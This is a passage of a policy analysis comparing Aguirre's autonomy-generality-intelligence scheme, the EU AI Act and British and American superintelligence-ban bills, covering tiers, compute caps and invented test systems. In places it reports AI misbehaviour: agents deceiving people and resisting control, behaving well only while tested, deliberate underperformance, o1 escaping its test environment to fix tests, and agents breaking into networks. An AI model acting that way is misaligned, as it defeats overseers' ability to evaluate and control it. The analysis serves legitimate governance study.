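| Autonomy | It can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
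| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that taught itself several games, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model. These examples date from early 2025. Today, an agent that keeps a company's accounts, writes software and negotiates by email for days would probably be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

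The definition of autonomy includes what someone can easily make a system do. A model offered only in a chat window would therefore not count as passive if a customer could turn it into an agent in an afternoon by adding a few tools. The Act's high-risk tier, by contrast, depends mostly on the provider's intended purpose.

The appendix sets a lower bar for intelligence than the essay's main argument suggests. Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human mental tasks at or above the level of top experts, and in 2025 he knew of none. To meet the appendix's bar, a general system only has to match human experts across a broad range of tasks, so the strict rules would apply well before full AGI.

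### Claiming a safe harbour

If a system lacks one of the properties, its maker can claim a safe harbour, which here means an exemption from the strictest form of liability. The maker then faces the ordinary rule, under which a victim usually has to show that somebody was at fault. Aguirre lists five grounds:

- The system is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below expert level at its intended tasks. His example is a trustworthy but limited personal assistant.
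- The system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, like a self-driving car.
- The system is passive, so it can hardly act or complete complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. It may still answer hard questions on any subject.
- The system is small. Its training compute and operating speed are below thresholds at least ten times lower than the caps.
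- The system is guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable, through either a proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

The maker has to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, to a public agency or an accredited auditor. For a small system, credible estimates of the compute are enough.

The exemption for small systems now looks too generous. A tenth of the training cap is 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If such a model also ran slowly enough, Anthropic could avoid strict liability for one of the world's most capable agents by submitting two estimates. Aguirre's wording allows legislators to choose a lower threshold,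 and McCandlish recommends regulating large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP.

### Liability when all three properties are present

A company that makes or hosts a system strong in all three properties, and has no safe harbour, would face strict, joint and several liability. "Strict" means the company must pay for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Aguirre notes that American law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. "Joint and several" means each responsible company can be made to pay for all the harm, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

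If the insurer's agent sent medical records to the wrong people, patients relying on a fault-based rule would have to work out whether the laboratory that developed the model, the start-up that built the agent or the insurer was at fault. Under Aguirre's rule, they could claim their whole loss from the laboratory or the start-up without proving that either was careless. The rule would not apply to the insurer if it only used the agent.

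Executives and board members would also be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

Aguirre hopes that companies facing these costs will not build full AGI until they can control it. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so damages are a weak deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt it. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He wants it as a first step because regulation is slow, and notes that the AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Once licensing rules exist, following them could become the safe harbour.

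### The five licensing tiers

A system's tier in the licensing scheme depends on how many of the three properties it is strong in, and systems that exceed the compute caps go in a top tier. Aguirre does not give an example for each tier, so the examples below follow from his definitions.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing | Siri |
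| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use | AlphaFold |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits | MuZero |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, plus requirements such as a kill switch nobody can remove | An expert-level office agent |
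| RT-4 | Exceeds a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | A model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The tiers and the safe harbours can treat the same product differently. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert is narrow, so its maker avoids strict liability. But it is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2, so its maker would have to register it before training and have it audited before release.

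RT-3 would allow systems that come with a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a numerical estimate of the probability that something will go wrong and a reason to believe that estimate, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always shut a system down. In 2025 such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI tools to extend them. RT-3 would keep the leading agents off the market until such proofs, or something equally convincing, exist for them.

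The essay is inconsistent about when the guarantee is due. In the main text, it is due before development at the top end of the scale. In the appendix, developers need an approved plan before training and the guarantee only before release. The earlier deadline fits Aguirre's reasoning better. He warns that building a system and then deciding whether it is too dangerous is itself dangerous, because companies will be under great pressure to use what they have paid for, and somebody may leak or steal the system.

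The rule would still depend partly on use and subject matter. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That could bring in a biology model like ESM3, which the EU can hardly designate because its rules require a general-purpose model. He would also ban the development of some systems outright, such as those designed to escape confinement or copy themselves. Open-weight models would not be exempt from the safety criteria, and regulators would have to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

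### Limits on training and operation

Aguirre sets one series of limits on the total compute used for a model and another on how many operations per second a system runs. He roughly estimates that 10^18 FLOP per second corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Rule | Total compute (FLOP) | Operating speed (FLOP per second) | Approximate number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a regulator | 10^25 | 10^18 | 1,000 |
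| Highest possible safe harbour for small systems | 10^26 | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Cap | 10^27 | 10^20 | 100,000 |

A developer must report a model that passes either of the two reporting figures. In each row, a cluster running at the stated speed would reach the total in ten million seconds, or nearly four months. The caps are mainly a backstop against superintelligence. Aguirre says a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI unless the limit is quite low, so he relies on liability and licensing to do that.

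In March 2025 the training cap exceeded the compute used for any existing model. The largest models have now almost reached it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the New York Times puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, and its comparison with the first GPT model implies about 9 × 10^26. The next generation may exceed the cap. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has delayed until January, will need about 1.5 × 10^27. If Nesov is right, the cap would prohibit that training run.

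However, the cap would not restrict the Claude models that advanced the state of the art with less than a tenth as much compute. The user who started the LessWrong thread calls this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Aguirre foresaw the problem and wrote that the limit might have to be lowered or replaced with rules based on capability. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at the same rate, one that needed 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 would need only about 2 × 10^26 today.

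AI companies are discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the main round of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories not exceed limits based on loss and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss would reflect better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which models learn skills such as writing code.

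### What counts towards the caps

Aguirre's way of counting compute closes a gap in the EU's rules by including the training of a distilled model's larger parent, which the Commission's guidelines leave out. For example, the invented model with 30 billion parameters learns from a parent trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP under the guidelines, which is below the EU threshold. Under Aguirre's method it is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer would have to report the model and could not claim the exemption for small systems. The same method could push GPT-6 Astra over the cap if OpenAI trained it on text generated by earlier large models.

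The main text applies the cap of 10^27 FLOP to all the compute behind any single output, including training. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would have 10^26 FLOP left for any one task. At the fastest permitted speed, it would use that up in less than twelve days.

The speed cap applies to a whole system of connected models. Under Aguirre's definition, a company's chats with different customers should not be added together, because the computation behind one chat can't affect another, but thousands of agents sharing their results on one project would count as a single system. In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is roughly 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP a second, so a single project using the whole site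 would break the cap, though most companies' agents would stay far below it.

Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips themselves. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", perhaps the chip's manufacturer at first, which could stop the computation by withholding permission. Only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, so he thinks regulators could enforce the limits without monitoring ordinary computer users. The United States would begin by asking companies to pause any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries, overseen by an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

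### Aguirre's criticism of the AI Act

Aguirre expects the AI Act to reduce some risks significantly and to make even American companies more transparent. But he thinks its reach is too limited, because enforcement against companies based in the United States is weak and military AI is exempt. He also objects that the Act does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk and does not prevent their development, "only their EU deployment".

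He wrote before the AI Office had its enforcement powers. The Office has since questioned American companies, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Neither power would stop a company willing to give up its European customers, and the military exclusion still applies, so the first criticism remains fairly strong.

The Act does not automatically keep AGI off the EU market, so Aguirre is, if anything, too generous to it on that point. He is a little unfair about development, since the Commission applies the systemic-risk duties from the start of training, but a company that meets those duties can still build AGI.

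The EU could not solve the problem of reach just by adopting Aguirre's rule. He says developers can generally get around a local ban by moving elsewhere, so he wants a treaty and controls on chips.

### Restricting long-term planning agents instead

A rule could also target agents regardless of how general they are. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

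Cohen and colleagues begin with an AI trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its reward. If people might withhold the reward, a system that plans far ahead has a strong incentive to take control away from them. They also think that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, even if nobody trained them in this way.

Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that can tell a test from real use has a reason to behave well until the test is over. This is a serious objection to the EU's Code of Practice, which relies heavily on testing, though it does tell evaluators to guard against deliberate underperformance. The objection would also rule out much of the evidence that a developer might put in a safety case. Aguirre would let a developer proceed with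 a strong enough guarantee, whereas Cohen and colleagues' core proposal is that nobody should be allowed to build such agents.

The two rules would treat some systems differently. An agent might do nothing but manage a pension fund's investments, planning decades ahead far better than any person. Aguirre's scheme would put it in RT-2 because it is narrow, and its maker could sell it after an audit. Cohen and colleagues' proposal might forbid it. A brilliant chatbot that only answered questions would fall outside their proposal, provided it really did no long-term planning.

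Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, relies still more directly on autonomy and would regulate agents by how extensively they operate on their own. Either rule would be simpler than a three-part test, but the regulator would need a reliable way to measure planning or autonomy.

### Turning a tool into an agent

One objection to any tool-only rule is that customers can turn a capable chatbot into an agent without changing the underlying model. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and that pushing autonomy, generality or intelligence very far tends to increase the other two.

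Training can have the same effect without any help from customers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI tends to behave more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

A tool's advice can also lead people to give it more power. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical in which someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, which include the AI itself. If a manager asks how to run a purchasing department as cheaply as possible, the accurate answer may be to let the AI run it.

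Aguirre suggests training models with limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. His definition of autonomy also helps, because it covers systems that someone can easily turn into agents. But this makes the rule much broader than "tool-only" suggests. If the best general chatbots can be turned into agents with a few hours' work, they belong in RT-3 too, and their developers would have to make them weaker or narrower, or find a way to guarantee their safety.

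### The economic pressure towards agents

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep preferring agents because agents are worth more. One reason is speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, making the program faster can at most double the overall speed unless the supervisor is removed.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Branwen says that from about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

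Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument is less certain than the economic one, because today's models gain much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting. Still, the reinforcement learning that Kaplan describes, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, is some evidence for Branwen's view.

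Branwen accepts that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. That supports strong enforcement more than it supports having no rule. Liability could also make tools more profitable than agents. If an agent earned a company €10 million a year more than a tool but added €12 million in expected damages, the tool would be the better choice. This works only if the courts can trace harm to the agent and the company can afford to pay. A rival in a country without the rule would still have the advantage, so the pressure is a much bigger problem for a national law than for a treaty.

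### Work that already depends on agents

When Aguirre published his essay, most general AI still worked as an assistant, and companies were only beginning to focus on agents. Agents are now widely used to produce software, run parts of businesses and handle personal tasks, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the evaluation group METR found one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI estimates nearly two billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

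Aguirre's scheme would allow some of these. He counts advanced coding assistants as tools, along with competent agents that are narrow and controllable. A general agent running on a cheap, weaker model would be in RT-2, so it could stay on sale only with an approved safety case and independent audits. The most capable general agents would be in RT-3, so a software company that leaves one to write and test code overnight would have to use a narrower agent or have its staff direct the work step by step.

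Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under a tool-only rule. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at its task, and DeepMind trained it with about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real loss, but argues that people can wait and still get the benefits of AGI later, whereas a disaster may be irreversible.

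That argument is more persuasive for systems nobody has built yet than for products people use every day. Aguirre writes that rolling back a capability is exceedingly difficult once it has spread, which was one of his reasons for acting early. A legislature that adopted his tiers now would have to decide what happens to RT-3 agents already on sale, which the tiers do not address.

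## Applying the British and American bills to ban superintelligence

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would make it a crime to build superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain on 8 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States on 23 September. Sanders and Casar acted partly because of the summer's break-ins by AI agents, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bills define superintelligence differently, and neither requires the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre targets.

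### What the British bill bans

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The provisions described here come from the May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The September bill's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", but other clauses may have changed more.

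Under the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how clever or versatile the system is, so a program that surpassed every living mathematician would be lawful if it posed no such threat. A program that could do nothing except disable military networks might be illegal.

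The verbs in the definition differ a lot in strength. A system would need enormous power to neutralise the army, but it might circumvent the police just by hiding evidence of its actions. The requirement of serious damage to national security rules out most minor cases.

Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime. The ban would also bind the Crown, including the armed forces, whereas the EU Act excludes military AI.

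### Precursor skills and independence

Few developers would set out to build something that can neutralise the army. Much of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from its rules on "precursors" to superintelligence, which include four skills:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating or deceiving people into seriously harmful actions
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire infrastructure, services or staff
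- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". It can still count as independent when a person is involved if that person has only a nominal role, only provides resources or access, only carries out the system's instructions, or otherwise lacks meaningful control over the important steps.

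Under the bill, a product that looks like a passive tool can still be independent. A chatbot would be independent if it could design a biological weapon and tell a novice exactly what to mix, because the novice would only be following instructions. An agent that can break into a network after working alone for two days is also independent. But if a security tester chooses each target and asks a chatbot for one piece of code at a time, she is directing the attack, so her work does not show that the chatbot has the skill to carry it out independently.

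### When improving a model becomes a crime

The draft makes it a crime to do anything designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. This includes work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, meaning one that a qualified expert would consider a meaningful increase. Having a precursor skill is not in itself an offence.

A British laboratory that deliberately trained an agent to be clearly better at breaking into networks autonomously would therefore commit the offence, even if the agent was far from superintelligent. The laboratory could not defend itself by citing the intended benefits, such as better security testing, or by showing that it followed a voluntary code of practice.

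A company could be guilty of recklessness even if it only wanted a better programming assistant. If its work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or making it easier to develop. The prosecution would still have to show that the company had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have.

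The Home Secretary would require developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour during training, and manage other abilities that could carry over into the precursor skills. Programming is one such ability, because a model that understands software well is better able to find weaknesses in it.

The draft separately bans work aimed at letting AI carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals or methods of the research and nobody has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer could let an agent code and run an experiment she had designed, but she could not have a group of agents choose and run the next hundred experiments overnight. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies only to consider automated AI research as a possible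 source of systemic risk.

### British penalties and reach

Anyone convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or of automating AI research, could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For each day the offence continued, the court could add up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. The EU Act's highest turnover-based fine is 7 per cent, and the Act provides for no prison terms.

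The British offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. A British bank could therefore use a Californian agent with strong precursor skills, as long as the agent was not superintelligent. EU law, by contrast, applies to foreign developers if they sell in the EU.

### What the American bill bans

The American bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or mental tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

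Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had earlier used wider wording. Their summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match people across "a broad range" of domains and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would probably cover a system that was as good as people at half of all mental tasks and worse at the rest, but the later text, as Stan reports it, would not. It also matters which people the system has to beat, since the average adult is a much lower standard than the best specialist in each field.

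The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

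The American bill uses the same 10^25 threshold as the EU's systemic-risk rules. The EU would let the developer of the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters continue if it managed the risks, but the American bill would make it stop work. The bill's pause would not cover the distilled model with 30 billion parameters, even if it outperformed larger models.

People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams describes as losing the right to do business.

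Accounts differ on how the bill would treat dangerous abilities short of superintelligence. Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes fix a system and keep it. An outright ban on systems able to deceive people would cover almost every current chatbot, since almost all of them can write a convincing lie.

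### Whether models on sale would already be illegal

The leading models of late 2026 probably do not meet the British definition of superintelligence. Some have broken into companies' systems, but that is a long way from overcoming a country's army or government. However, many almost certainly have at least one precursor skill. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the most advanced models could increasingly complete long, complex tasks with little or no human involvement once the task was set. The agents in the summer's break-ins worked this way.

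These models could stay on sale, but British developers would find it hard to improve them lawfully. Narayan cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a model released ten months after its predecessor could handle tasks four times as long, which an expert would surely call a material improvement. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop using a system whose precursor skills were approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule. Each order could last up to six months and could be renewed.

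The American breadth test is harder to apply. OpenAI's president said the company's Astra model, released on 3 September, could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in making that claim. If the claim is right, Astra might meet the wording of the sponsors' summary, which only requires a system to match people. The later text requires a system to outperform people in most domains, which Astra would not necessarily do.

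The pause is much easier to apply. Astra's training reportedly took almost a hundred times the limit, so OpenAI would have to stop developing it further. It is less clear whether customers could keep using Astra in the meantime, because the pause applies to development and the charter requirement for sales would come later.

### How far the bills leave tools alone

The sponsors of both bills say they want to keep the benefits of AI. Introducing the British bill in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sobel said AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine but that superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage". Casar, who was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, said the American bill would not pause all AI systems. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had argued for a British ban on economic grounds,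 saying that the country could not safely use AI for growth without regulating the most advanced systems.

Most specialised tools would be allowed under either bill. A program that only reads X-rays has none of the four precursor skills in the British bill, does not outperform people in most domains, and would normally need far less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

General tools are less protected from a ban, especially in the United States. The breadth test has no condition about autonomy, so it would ban a chatbot that outperformed people in most fields even if it could only answer questions. Aguirre would exempt a reliably passive chatbot from the strictest liability and put it in a lower licensing tier.

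The British bill is closer to Aguirre on autonomy, because a precursor skill counts only if the system can exercise it independently. But the bill does not require generality. It would bar a British company from deliberately improving an agent whose only skill was breaking into networks, whereas Aguirre's scheme is generally more lenient towards narrow systems. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal that Sobel backed, put autonomy in the definition of superintelligence itself, which covered systems that could "autonomously compromise national security".

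The British bill mainly restricts dangerous abilities that a system can use on its own, and the American bill mainly restricts how broad and how advanced a system's abilities are, so neither is quite a tool-only rule.

### Compute limits in a proposed treaty

Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban. The British draft would require the Home Secretary to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months, but it does not set the treaty's compute limits.

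The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. Countries would also have to register and monitor clusters with the computing power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas reporting in Aguirre's scheme starts at the equivalent of about 1,000.

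The cap is a tenth of the figure in the American bill and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. It would bar even the invented 30-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A low limit leaves more room for error as developers learn to do more with less compute, but it would also stop companies from training many new models that are far from superintelligent.

### Support and prospects

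More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the British bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel has also joined a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

The British government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its policy is to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is closer to the EU's rules on uses than to either superintelligence ban. The government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

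Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for new legislation. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support, although MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes about Sobel's bill.

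Some of the bill's aims could still become law by another route. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists "power to stop" and controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in British AI safeguards. On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such an agreement would fall far short of a legal limit on capability. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

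The American bill also has little chance of passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. The bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

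### Vague terms and work that moves abroad

Both bills set long prison sentences for offences that depend on concepts experts still dispute. The British government acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but said people must take the possibility seriously.

The British draft is more precise about precursors than about superintelligence, but some of its wording is still very broad. Its list of dangerous technology includes vehicles capable of causing physical harm. Read literally, this might cover an AI system that could design a delivery van by itself, although the van would have to present a substantial risk to public safety. The May draft also mistakenly links the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions to section 13(7), when the offence is in section 13(9).

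The Home Secretary could make the rules clearer through regulations that prescribe tests and thresholds for a material improvement, though the test results would not be conclusive. The draft also provides for a self-reporting scheme, so that developers who took the required measures would not be afraid to report an accidental improvement. Even so, developers often cannot know how much a skill will improve until the model is finished, and it is hard to justify leaving them with that uncertainty when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

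The other main objection is that a national ban would just move the work abroad. The British government made a similar argument in September when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It said blocking a system in Britain would do little if it was still available or being developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. In the United States, critics of a pause worry that China would carry on.

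ControlAI presents its bill as a first step towards an international agreement. Sanders also accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would take cooperation with China, and compares the task to negotiating the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar answers those who oppose a mandatory pause without a treaty by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

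The objection is much stronger against the British bill. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Google could move the work to California without breaking British law. An American ban would directly bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it could slow the most advanced work considerably even before China agreed to any restrictions.

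## Six AI systems judged under each set of rules

The six systems in this section are invented. Each tests a particular trigger, so they do not show how many real products the rules would apply to. The last column lists the properties that are strong in each system under Aguirre's definitions.

| System | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Strong in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Companion app | Tells lonely adults that their virtual friend will be deleted unless they pay | 5 × 10^22 | None |
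| B. City program | Learns from city records to score residents' behaviour, then cuts housing benefit for people with low scores | Under 10^18 | None |
| C. Protein model | Designs proteins for drug companies to a scientist's specification | 2 × 10^25 | Intelligence |
| D. Coding agent | Writes software and does research for paying customers, for days at a time | 5 × 10^26 | All three |
| E. In-house agent | Chooses and runs AI experiments for its maker, which will never sell it | 2 × 10^27 | All three |
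| F. Small agent | Does nearly everything D can, after training on text that D generated | 8 × 10^24 | All three |

D, E and F can each break into a computer network without a person directing the steps. D was on sale before any of the rules began, and the other five come later. All six are used in the EU, though E's only users are its maker's engineers, some of whom work in Dublin. The British and American columns below assume the maker works in the country concerned.

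"Free" means the rule adds no special duty, though other laws may still apply. "Disputed" means the result depends on a contested reading.

| System | AI Act | Aguirre's scheme | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Companion app | Banned | Free | Free (disputed) | Unclear |
| B. City program | Banned | Free | Free | Free |
| C. Protein model | Free (disputed) | Allowed with duties | Unclear | Development banned during the pause |
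| D. Coding agent | Allowed with duties | Banned without a safety guarantee | Allowed with duties, but improving it is banned | Development banned during the pause; sale banned (disputed) |
| E. In-house agent | Unclear | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| F. Small agent | Allowed with duties | Banned without a safety guarantee | Unclear | Banned (disputed) |

The Act bans the two weakest systems, which the other rules mostly do not cover. It allows the coding agent and does not clearly cover the in-house agent, although these two most worry supporters of capability restrictions.

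### The companion app and the city program

The lie about deletion makes the companion app illegal in the EU. It is a deceptive technique that gets people to make payments they would not otherwise make, and some of them lose their savings. Exploiting users' loneliness would not by itself make the app illegal, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities covered by the ban on exploitation.

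The app is too weak to concern Aguirre. If it could persuade people as well as an expert salesperson, it would arguably count as strong in intelligence and move up to his RT-1 tier, where an authority might ask for a safety case before release.

ControlAI's draft British bill comes closer to covering the app, because it lists manipulating people into serious material harm as a precursor skill. But it counts the skill only if it is "not materially limited by the nature of the action". An app that can only talk people into paying for a virtual friend probably doesn't meet that condition. A chatbot that could talk them into emptying a bank account, abandoning their medication or attacking someone would be more likely to meet it.

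Whether the American bill would ban the app is less certain. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans among the bill's precursor traits, and the app does deceive them. However, the bill defines such a trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the bill. It seems unlikely that a chatbot that begs for money could do that. If a court banned the app anyway, the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that was able to lie but never did.

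The city program is the easiest of the six to judge. It uses records of parking fines and badly sorted rubbish to decide who keeps their housing benefit. The Act bans it, regardless of its intelligence or compute, because those records have nothing to do with housing.

None of the other rules would stop the city from using the system. It might not even be an AI system under the British draft, which covers only systems that adapt their behaviour in ways their developers did not fully specify. A program that applies the same learned weights to every resident arguably doesn't adapt. Even if it does, it has no precursor skills, so a family could lose its home over parking fines without anyone breaking a capability restriction.

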